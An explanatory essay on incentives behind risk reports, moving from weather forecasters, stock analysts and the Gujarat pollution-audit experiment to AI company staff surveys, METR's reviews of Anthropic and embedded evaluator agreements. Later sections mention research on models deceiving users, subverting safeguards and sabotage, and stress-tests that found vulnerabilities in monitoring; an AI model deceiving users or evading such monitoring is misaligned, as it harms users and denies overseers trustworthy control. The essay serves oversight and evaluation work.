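In the 1970s, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler found that rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service were well calibrated. Its forecasters had frequent practice and quick feedback, since they found out every day whether it had rained, whereas economists get one figure for annual growth each year. As employees of a public agency, the forecasters also had little reason to prefer one number over another.

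Commercial broadcasters need viewers, which gives them a reason to overstate small chances of rain. Viewers who get soaked after hearing "5%" blame the forecaster, but they soon forget carrying an umbrella for nothing. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. According to Silver, the company admitted that it did this on purpose, whereas this kind of bias usually has to be inferred from statistics.

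The shading reduces accuracy only slightly. If the true chance is 5%, reporting 20% raises the expected Brier score from about 0.05 to 0.07. Daily feedback let outsiders discover the practice, but the company continued because most viewers didn't compare calibration records. Fast feedback seems to keep forecasters honest only if the people they want to please look at the results.

Whether people overstate or understate a risk also depends on which mistake they get blamed for. An outside evaluator who expects blame for missing a dangerous AI model has the same reason as the broadcaster to overstate a small risk, while a manager at the company who expects blame for a needless delay has a reason to understate it.

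Even excellent calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster is honest. Marinovic and colleagues point out that someone who reports the long-run frequency of rain every day will pass a calibration test. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can score almost perfectly by choosing reports with a suitable random rule.

### Stock analysts who please two audiences

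Stock analysts estimate companies' profits and recommend whether to buy their shares. Many work for banks that also earn fees by selling new shares for those companies, so an optimistic analyst can help the bank win that business.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked the careers of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a more prestigious firm, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down to a less prestigious one. But among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast higher profits than their colleagues did were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

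Hong and Kubik found that an analyst's career depended less on accuracy and more on optimism when the analyst's firm had sold shares for the company being covered. Accuracy also mattered less during the internet stock boom of the late 1990s than it had before. They found a similar but weaker pattern when they looked at which analysts were assigned to the most important companies.

This study shows what employers rewarded, but it can't show that any analyst misreported, because a sincere optimist would have gained as much as someone who pretended to be optimistic. If firms promote people with convenient opinions, the firms' reports will lean that way even if everyone is honest. Similarly, an AI company that promotes researchers who think its models are safe could end up with reassuring risk estimates.

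Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, separated sincere optimism from shading by comparing an analyst's recommendation to buy or sell a company's stock with the same analyst's forecast of its earnings. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both, while a strategic analyst has reasons to treat them differently. Company managers like enthusiastic recommendations, and small investors tend to follow them, though large investors know to discount them. But shortly before announcing results, managers prefer a low earnings forecast, because they can then report that they beat it.

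Malmendier and Shanthikumar used data on 2,484 companies from 1994 to 2002. Among analysts whose firms had helped sell a company's shares, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative earnings forecasts, which sincere optimism can't easily explain. Analysts without such ties did not show this pattern as a group. When the researchers scored analysts individually, however, they found signs of strategic behaviour in 44% to 76% of those without ties, depending on the measure. The wide range suggests that the method is better at detecting strategic behaviour in a group than at measuring how many of its members engage in it. Analysts who behaved this way tended to keep doing so, which could help an employer or a regulator decide whose advice to check.

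The test can detect insincerity but can't confirm sincerity, because an analyst who is positive in both statements may be sincere or may be distorting a belief that was positive anyway. But it doesn't require anyone to know the truth about the company, which makes it attractive for AI supervision. An organisation could compare what the same person says about a model to two audiences with opposite preferences, such as customers who want reassurance and an internal committee that allocates money for safety work. A large difference on the same question would need explaining.

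Competition may also reduce the bias. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, who used mergers between brokerage firms as a natural experiment. Forecasts tended to be less biased when more analysts covered a company. A single optimist is easier to spot, and less useful to the company, when several other analysts also publish forecasts.

### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

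Credit ratings are closer to probability reports than earnings forecasts are, because a rating is a coarse judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower (the issuer) usually chooses and pays the agency that rates its debt.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies of how credit ratings are affected when issuers pay for them. In one, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between borrowers can't explain this. The agencies may have used different methods, but that alone shouldn't make their ratings differ more when more business is at stake.

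John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt before the financial crisis. One team issued the ratings, and another monitored them internally afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency thus had better information than its ratings conveyed. This doesn't establish that the rating team lied, since people who work closely with clients may come to share their optimism.

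As with stock analysts, both accuracy and avoiding bad news help credit rating analysts' careers. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being overly negative were about twice as likely to be promoted.

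In these studies, the people being judged both choose and pay their judges, so it is difficult to tell what would happen if they did neither. Regulators have mostly made small changes to this arrangement. In 2008, for example, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to require payment in advance, so that issuers could no longer wait to see a rating before paying for it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors who are chosen and paid by those they audit, so they tested one.

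### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. Auditors needed qualifications and regular recertification, could not work for the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report.

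In practice, the state's pollution regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely read them. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues enrolled 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for two years. It changed four things:

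- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
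- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories under the usual system. Auditors there didn't expect this, and the results had no effect on their pay. The table gives the results across all pollutants, with the figures for the new system worked out from the published estimates:

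| Share of readings | Auditors | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, usual system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Within the legal limit, new system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |
| Just below the limit, usual system | 36.7% | 9.7% | 27.0 points |
| Just below the limit, new system | 17.9% | 9.4% | 8.5 points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, about 29% of readings were false passes, where the auditor reported a reading within the limit but the factory was over it. The new system reduced false passes by about 80%.

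The readings for airborne particles are the clearest evidence that these weren't innocent errors. Under the usual system, 73% of auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks. Faulty instruments would have produced errors on both sides of the limit. If factories had been aiming to pollute exactly as much as the law allowed, the back-checks would have clustered below the limit too, but 59% of them were above it. Auditors even reported some very clean factories as only just within the limit, perhaps because inventing a typical passing reading was cheaper than measuring.

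### Why the same auditors reported differently

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the new system, so the difference didn't come only from more honest firms joining the experiment. A more direct comparison, between these firms' readings and the back-checks, gave a result in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

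This suggests that hiring people of good character may not solve the problem. These firms' staff may have disliked lying, but that didn't prevent false reports when the factory was the client. That dislike may have made the new system work better, but the experiment couldn't measure its effect.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the regulator acted on honest reports mainly when violations were extreme. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than 50%.

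Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have failed alone. Auditors could simply have pocketed a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Back-checks would have had less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Random assignment wouldn't have helped if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

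Accuracy pay began only in the second year, which provides some weaker evidence about its effect. During the first year, auditors under the new system reported gradually lower pollution, probably because the factories were becoming cleaner. At the start of the second year, their readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the usual system. The timing is consistent with an effect of accuracy pay, and the jump remained when the researchers allowed for more complicated trends.

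But the mix of audit firms also changed between the years. To explain the payment formula, the researchers had shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were, so some may have improved because they learned that back-checks had detected their misreporting. Because the researchers had no first-year back-checks for the usual system, this comparison uses reported pollution instead of the gap between reports and back-checks. Accuracy pay probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The 80% reduction in false passes comes from the end of the second year, so it includes any effect of accuracy pay.

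Back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. When the researchers began checking factories under the usual system, audit firms that had recently had a client checked became more accurate at the other factories under that system. They seem to have realised that their work there might now be checked too.

The payments for accuracy were modest, with the best-paid auditors earning 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the worst-paid. In theory, such a sum can't outweigh a large outside stake. It didn't have to in Gujarat, because random assignment and central payment had already removed most of what an auditor could gain by pleasing the factory. An AI company that offers bonuses for accurate risk estimates while its staff hold valuable shares leaves that outside stake in place, and the experiment gives little reason to expect the bonuses to work.

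Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, and tentatively value the reduction in pollution at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal ways around it, such as back-checkers colluding with auditors. In a related paper, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under the usual system, so not every client wanted a lenient auditor.

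### Checking a probability

The auditors reported measurements, which a second team could check. If an auditor reports that smoke contains 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre and a second team finds 300 ten days later, at least one of them is wrong, and a pattern of such differences across many factories shows which one. But if one evaluator gives a 5% chance that an AI model will cause serious harm and another gives 20%, both may be reporting what they believe.

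Paying the first evaluator to match the second would bring back the problem with peer prediction, which is that it rewards people for guessing what someone else will say. This did no harm in Gujarat because the measurement they had to predict was done carefully, and the easiest way to predict it was to do the same.

A second team can still check many of the facts behind a probability. It can rerun a random fifth of the tests, confirm that the model received the tools and time the report describes, and count the failures the first team left out. Auditors in Gujarat falsified facts of this kind when they thought nobody would look. Such checks can't show whether "5%" was an honest summary of the evidence, but they make it harder to support a convenient number with made-up results.

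## Probability judgements by AI company staff

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, most of its automated tests of independent work had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on the opinions of sixteen employees. It therefore had few measurements that a second team could usefully have repeated.

### The Opus 4.6 survey

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the sixteen respondents chose a different answer.

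Anthropic then directly messaged the five people whose answers implied more risk. It concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and used this to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It also warned that such assessments would become much more ambiguous.

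The claim about the participants was wrong. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but "was clearly answering something different". The claim should have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim, and dropped the objection from an updated version.

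METR's more serious objection, published in May 2026, was that the scale was too coarse. An employee who put the chance at 1% and a colleague who put it at 45% would tick the same box, so even sixteen answers of "unlikely" could reflect an average estimate anywhere from zero to almost 50%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

On the coarse scale, an employee who wants the model released and believes it has a 30% chance of crossing a danger threshold has no reason to lie, because the true answer also supports release. But the company learns almost nothing from that answer, since a 30% chance is far from negligible.

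METR also thought the wording might have pushed answers down. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a safety level with stricter safeguards, and its opening line described staff answers as a main input on whether to rule that level out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR similarly worried that a direct follow-up might pressure respondents. The messages also mean that someone at the company knew who gave each answer.

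Following up with respondents on only one side can distort a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose eight of sixteen employees believe the chance is at least 50% and eight believe it is lower, but a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so eight people still tick a high answer. If the company talks only to those eight, it will correct the two who misread the question, which leaves six. It will miss the two who ticked a low answer by mistake, so the follow-up turns a correct count into one that is two too low. Contacting everyone, or a few people chosen at random from each side, would avoid this.

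METR classed the wording, the follow-up and the small sample as minor problems, and the scale as a significant one. It had no reason to think the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. It also agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it.

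### The Mythos Preview survey

Anthropic ran a similar survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that one of eighteen researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic said it suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed them further with the respondents.

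Todd contrasts these answers with the Opus 4.6 survey, in which, after the follow-up, nobody thought the model could qualify. Before the follow-up, five of sixteen people (31%) had chosen something above the lowest option. For Mythos Preview, four or five of eighteen did (22% or 28%), depending on whether the four include the person who thought the model was already good enough. Judging by first answers alone, staff were no more likely to choose something above the lowest option for the stronger model.

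The groups were small and the questions may have differed, so this doesn't show that opinion stayed the same. But comparing corrected answers for one model with uncorrected answers for the next exaggerates any change.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to expect lower numbers after further discussion, because it believed people had misunderstood the threshold in the previous survey. However, if the organisers can predict which way a conversation will move the answers, the staff probably can too, and some might give the lower answer at once to avoid the conversation.

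### Just under a factor of two

METR had also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic's later policy covers this possibility through its threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company can meet the threshold by expecting that pace, even if it hasn't yet observed it. AI, rather than faster growth in computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

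In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic shared a private version of the report with METR that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

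In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so calling it a lie would be unfair, but it omitted how uncertain that guess was. Suppose the company privately saw a 40% chance that it had passed the threshold. "Not yet" would still be the more likely answer, but a reader could easily take it to mean a chance of 5% or 10%. Anthropic did publicly admit to being less confident than before, but it didn't say how confident it still was.

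An estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 does not show misreporting of the kind found among the Gujarat auditors, whose readings clustered just below the legal limit. It took many readings and back-checks to expose the auditors, whereas this is a single estimate, which METR calculated from figures that Anthropic supplied.

The closest thing to a back-check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about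 task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. These ranges are too wide to show that "below two" was false in August.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. That difficulty reasonably explains the uncertainty in the private report, but not why the public report left so much of it out.

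Anthropic changed its answer in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but on 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

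A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR (2026) had tested the model and also thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Zinner points out that the document and the announcement to investors can both be true, because the document covers one model, while the announcement reflects the progress Anthropic expects across its research.

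Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious known risk out of its share prospectus, so the people who write the prospectus have a reason not to understate the risk. That legal exposure could have influenced the timing of Anthropic's announcement, as could the assessment METR had published five days earlier, but new evidence from inside the company could explain the timing equally well.

### Honest mistakes about how much AI helps

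Even candid employees may not know how much AI speeds up their work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. Depending on the question, the median respondent said AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. The median answer for speed was 3 times. Value and speed can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

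METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Most people in the survey had no obvious reason to mislead METR, so the overstatements were probably honest mistakes. But the sample was far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part.

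METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they adjusted their answers because they knew about its earlier research on how people misjudge AI's help. It also considers it possible that they adjusted too far, or that their work is different. Their answers are therefore not a reliable standard for judging everyone else's.

The best-known of those earlier findings comes from a randomised trial in early 2025, in which sixteen developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. An error of that size would be, for example, believing that AI had cut the time a task took by 20% when it had added 20%. No product launch depended on their answers. Such errors exaggerate what AI can do, but an employee who wants to keep a model below a danger threshold would understate it, so the two biases can partly cancel out.

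The 2025 trial is out of date because AI tools have improved enormously since then. METR ran another trial later that year, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI speeds up developers. Outsiders who distrusted what staff said about their own productivity have also made mistakes. Todd reports that when Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research estimated that labour productivity had really risen by a factor of about 1.6. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

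By October, Anthropic staff were saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. This could be consistent with METR's estimate that overall progress had doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, uses a simple model to explain why. Faster researchers find better methods sooner, but progress also depends on growth in computing power, which they don't speed up. They also need computing power for their experiments, so working four times as fast might only double the rate at which they find better methods.

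If each source accounts for half of progress, and *L* is how many times faster the researchers work, then

overall speed-up = ½ + ½√*L*.

A fourfold gain for researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast, a ninefold gain twice as fast and a twelvefold gain about 2.2 times as fast. Cotra also allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, and tentatively concludes that researchers would now need to be about ten times faster to sustain a doubled pace. The staff's figure of twelve may therefore be less exaggerated than the 2025 trial suggests.

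That agreement depends on several guesses, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions on the messaging service Slack, where colleagues can see each other's choices. This lets people copy one another and gives them a reason not to stand out. Staff were more willing to disagree in interviews with METR. They had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

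### What staff stand to gain

Employees who own shares in an AI company have an outside financial stake in its decisions. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's share sale, then planned for November 2026, could be the largest ever. An employee with $1 million in shares who expects a delayed release to lower their value by 1% has $10,000 at stake, far more than any realistic payment for accuracy. But owning shares doesn't always give employees a reason to report a low probability. Investors might welcome the news that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, even if it also means that the company has crossed a danger threshold.

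The question about replacing an entry-level researcher also bears on people's own jobs. Some respondents may have been reluctant to say that a model could soon do work like theirs, while others may have wanted to look realistic about it. An employee might also worry that delaying a launch their manager cares about would harm their career. Loyalty to colleagues could also sway answers, even when the employee's career isn't at risk, especially if the form makes clear which answer would spare those colleagues extra work. Someone who has spent a year on a model may sincerely come to believe the convenient answer, as people assigned to one side of a dispute often do.

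Belief in the company's mission may be harder to guard against than greed. An employee who thinks that the world is safer if a careful company leads the field, and that a delay would help less careful rivals, might believe the danger is 55% likely but tick "unlikely". Their dislike of lying would do little to stop them, because they would see the lie as serving a good cause. A colleague who wants the whole industry to slow down could overstate the danger for the same reason.

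Staff can't always tell which answer the leadership would prefer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Employees who took this seriously might have expected the leadership to welcome a warning. The accountability experiments suggest that this uncertainty helps, because people think more carefully when they don't know what their audience wants to hear.

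Some people at AI companies give high estimates of risk in public. In 2025, for example, Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Such statements are evidence that a company's staff can voice alarming beliefs without losing their jobs, at least if they run the company. They are weaker evidence about how staff judge their own products. A 25% chance of disaster from AI in general doesn't oblige anyone to delay a particular model, and stating it may improve the speaker's standing with people who worry about AI. Even a much lower estimate of the risk from the company's next release would be harder to report, because the company might have to act on it.

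### Scoring the staff's forecasts

Staff would have more reason to think carefully if someone scored their forecasts. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey covers its wording, scale and follow-up in detail but mentions no payment or score for accuracy, and METR didn't recommend either. Companies could still be scoring forecasts privately. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines of code they write. This removes one reason to exaggerate how much AI helps, but it doesn't give them a reason to report accurate probabilities.

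The Opus 4.6 question had no clear outcome to score the answers against, but Anthropic also makes forecasts it can check. According to Mowshowitz, the internal data that Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's metrics. The company could ask each employee for the probability that its next model will exceed a certain benchmark score, then publish everyone's Brier scores internally after the model is tested. After a year it would know something about whose judgement to trust, although an accurate forecaster could still slightly distort a report if a release depended on it.

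METR suggests measuring how much AI helps by asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may have a more grounded view than individual workers. But a manager can also have more to lose from a delay, so a company that followed this advice could ask managers only about teams whose products they aren't responsible for.

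## Outside evaluators of AI companies

Outside evaluators need not own shares in the company they assess or answer to anyone who wants to release its models. But they can see the best evidence only if the company gives them access. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. The terms affect what the evaluators may publish and what they could lose by publishing it.

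### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that it can't veto METR's conclusions.

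Anthropic itself chose METR. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage, and METR spent most of them on data analysis. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

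Anthropic's free tokens are a small favour to METR, which raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic probably couldn't put METR out of business by withdrawing them. It could, however, make METR's work much less informative by withholding access to its unreleased models, which donors' money can't buy. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which makes it less dependent on any one company's goodwill.

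### A conclusion without most of its evidence

For the autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

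METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even that was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Because some of the material is redacted, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. For example, METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Another analyst with the same evidence might have said 50%. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most useful in such cases.

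In November, a committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

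METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In a companion review, written under the same redaction rights, METR questioned Anthropic's public claim to be below its early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the evidence in an earlier risk report. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have written neither, but readers can't tell from published criticism whether METR softened or left out anything else.

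METR's right to mention redactions is most useful when redactions are rare. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, with a few exceptions noted in the text. If one of those companies had removed a key test result, readers would have had reason to worry. When a company removes most of the important evidence for commercial reasons, readers learn very little from one more redaction. The two assessments had different subjects, though, and an account of how a company speeds up its research is likely to contain more trade secrets than an account of whether its AI agents misbehave.

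An evaluator can also judge the redactions in a company's report. In March, METR (2026) read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing material mattered. This gives readers an independent opinion on the redactions, but they still can't repeat the analysis.

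### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

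Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms outside evaluators work under. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to spend six weeks from early December studying OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

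Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that a released model deceived users in 2% of tests and an internal one did so in 20%, the public would learn only the 2% figure.

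The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the 20% would reach people with some power to act on it. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and to judge whether it had responded well, outsiders would need the figure that Transluce can't publish.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, describes a longer project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encourages models to subvert safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

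*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

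The attestation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks by employees, but it also gives the company control over evidence that only employees have. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for three days and left no records, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI agrees that it happened. If OpenAI doesn't agree, Apollo can report that the company declined an attestation, but readers may not be able to tell whether the claim was alarming, trivial or wrong.

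METR's first project at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. METR and an employee of Redwood Research had already spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring, and they reported publicly that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI then invited METR back, which suggests that evaluators don't always lose access after publishing an unflattering report.

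Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is harder to call an outside evaluator. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If a harsh report lowered the chance of a future offer on that scale by one percentage point, Goodfire's owners would lose $50 million in expectation. Their refusal is some evidence that they care about more than the price.

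OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. OpenAI can ask an assessor to delay publication. A short delay gives it time to fix a security flaw, but with a delay that lasts beyond a model's release, people deciding whether to use the model on its first day won't have the findings.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

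Two months before OpenAI announced its agreements, a group of research organisations proposed stronger terms. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people who work for evaluators and would benefit from better terms, such as the chief executive of Transluce.

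The signatories want AI companies to use evaluators that the companies don't own or govern and have no other significant business with. They say evaluators shouldn't accept payment or any other reward that depends on their findings. They also call for protecting evaluators against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators can count on even after publishing something unflattering.

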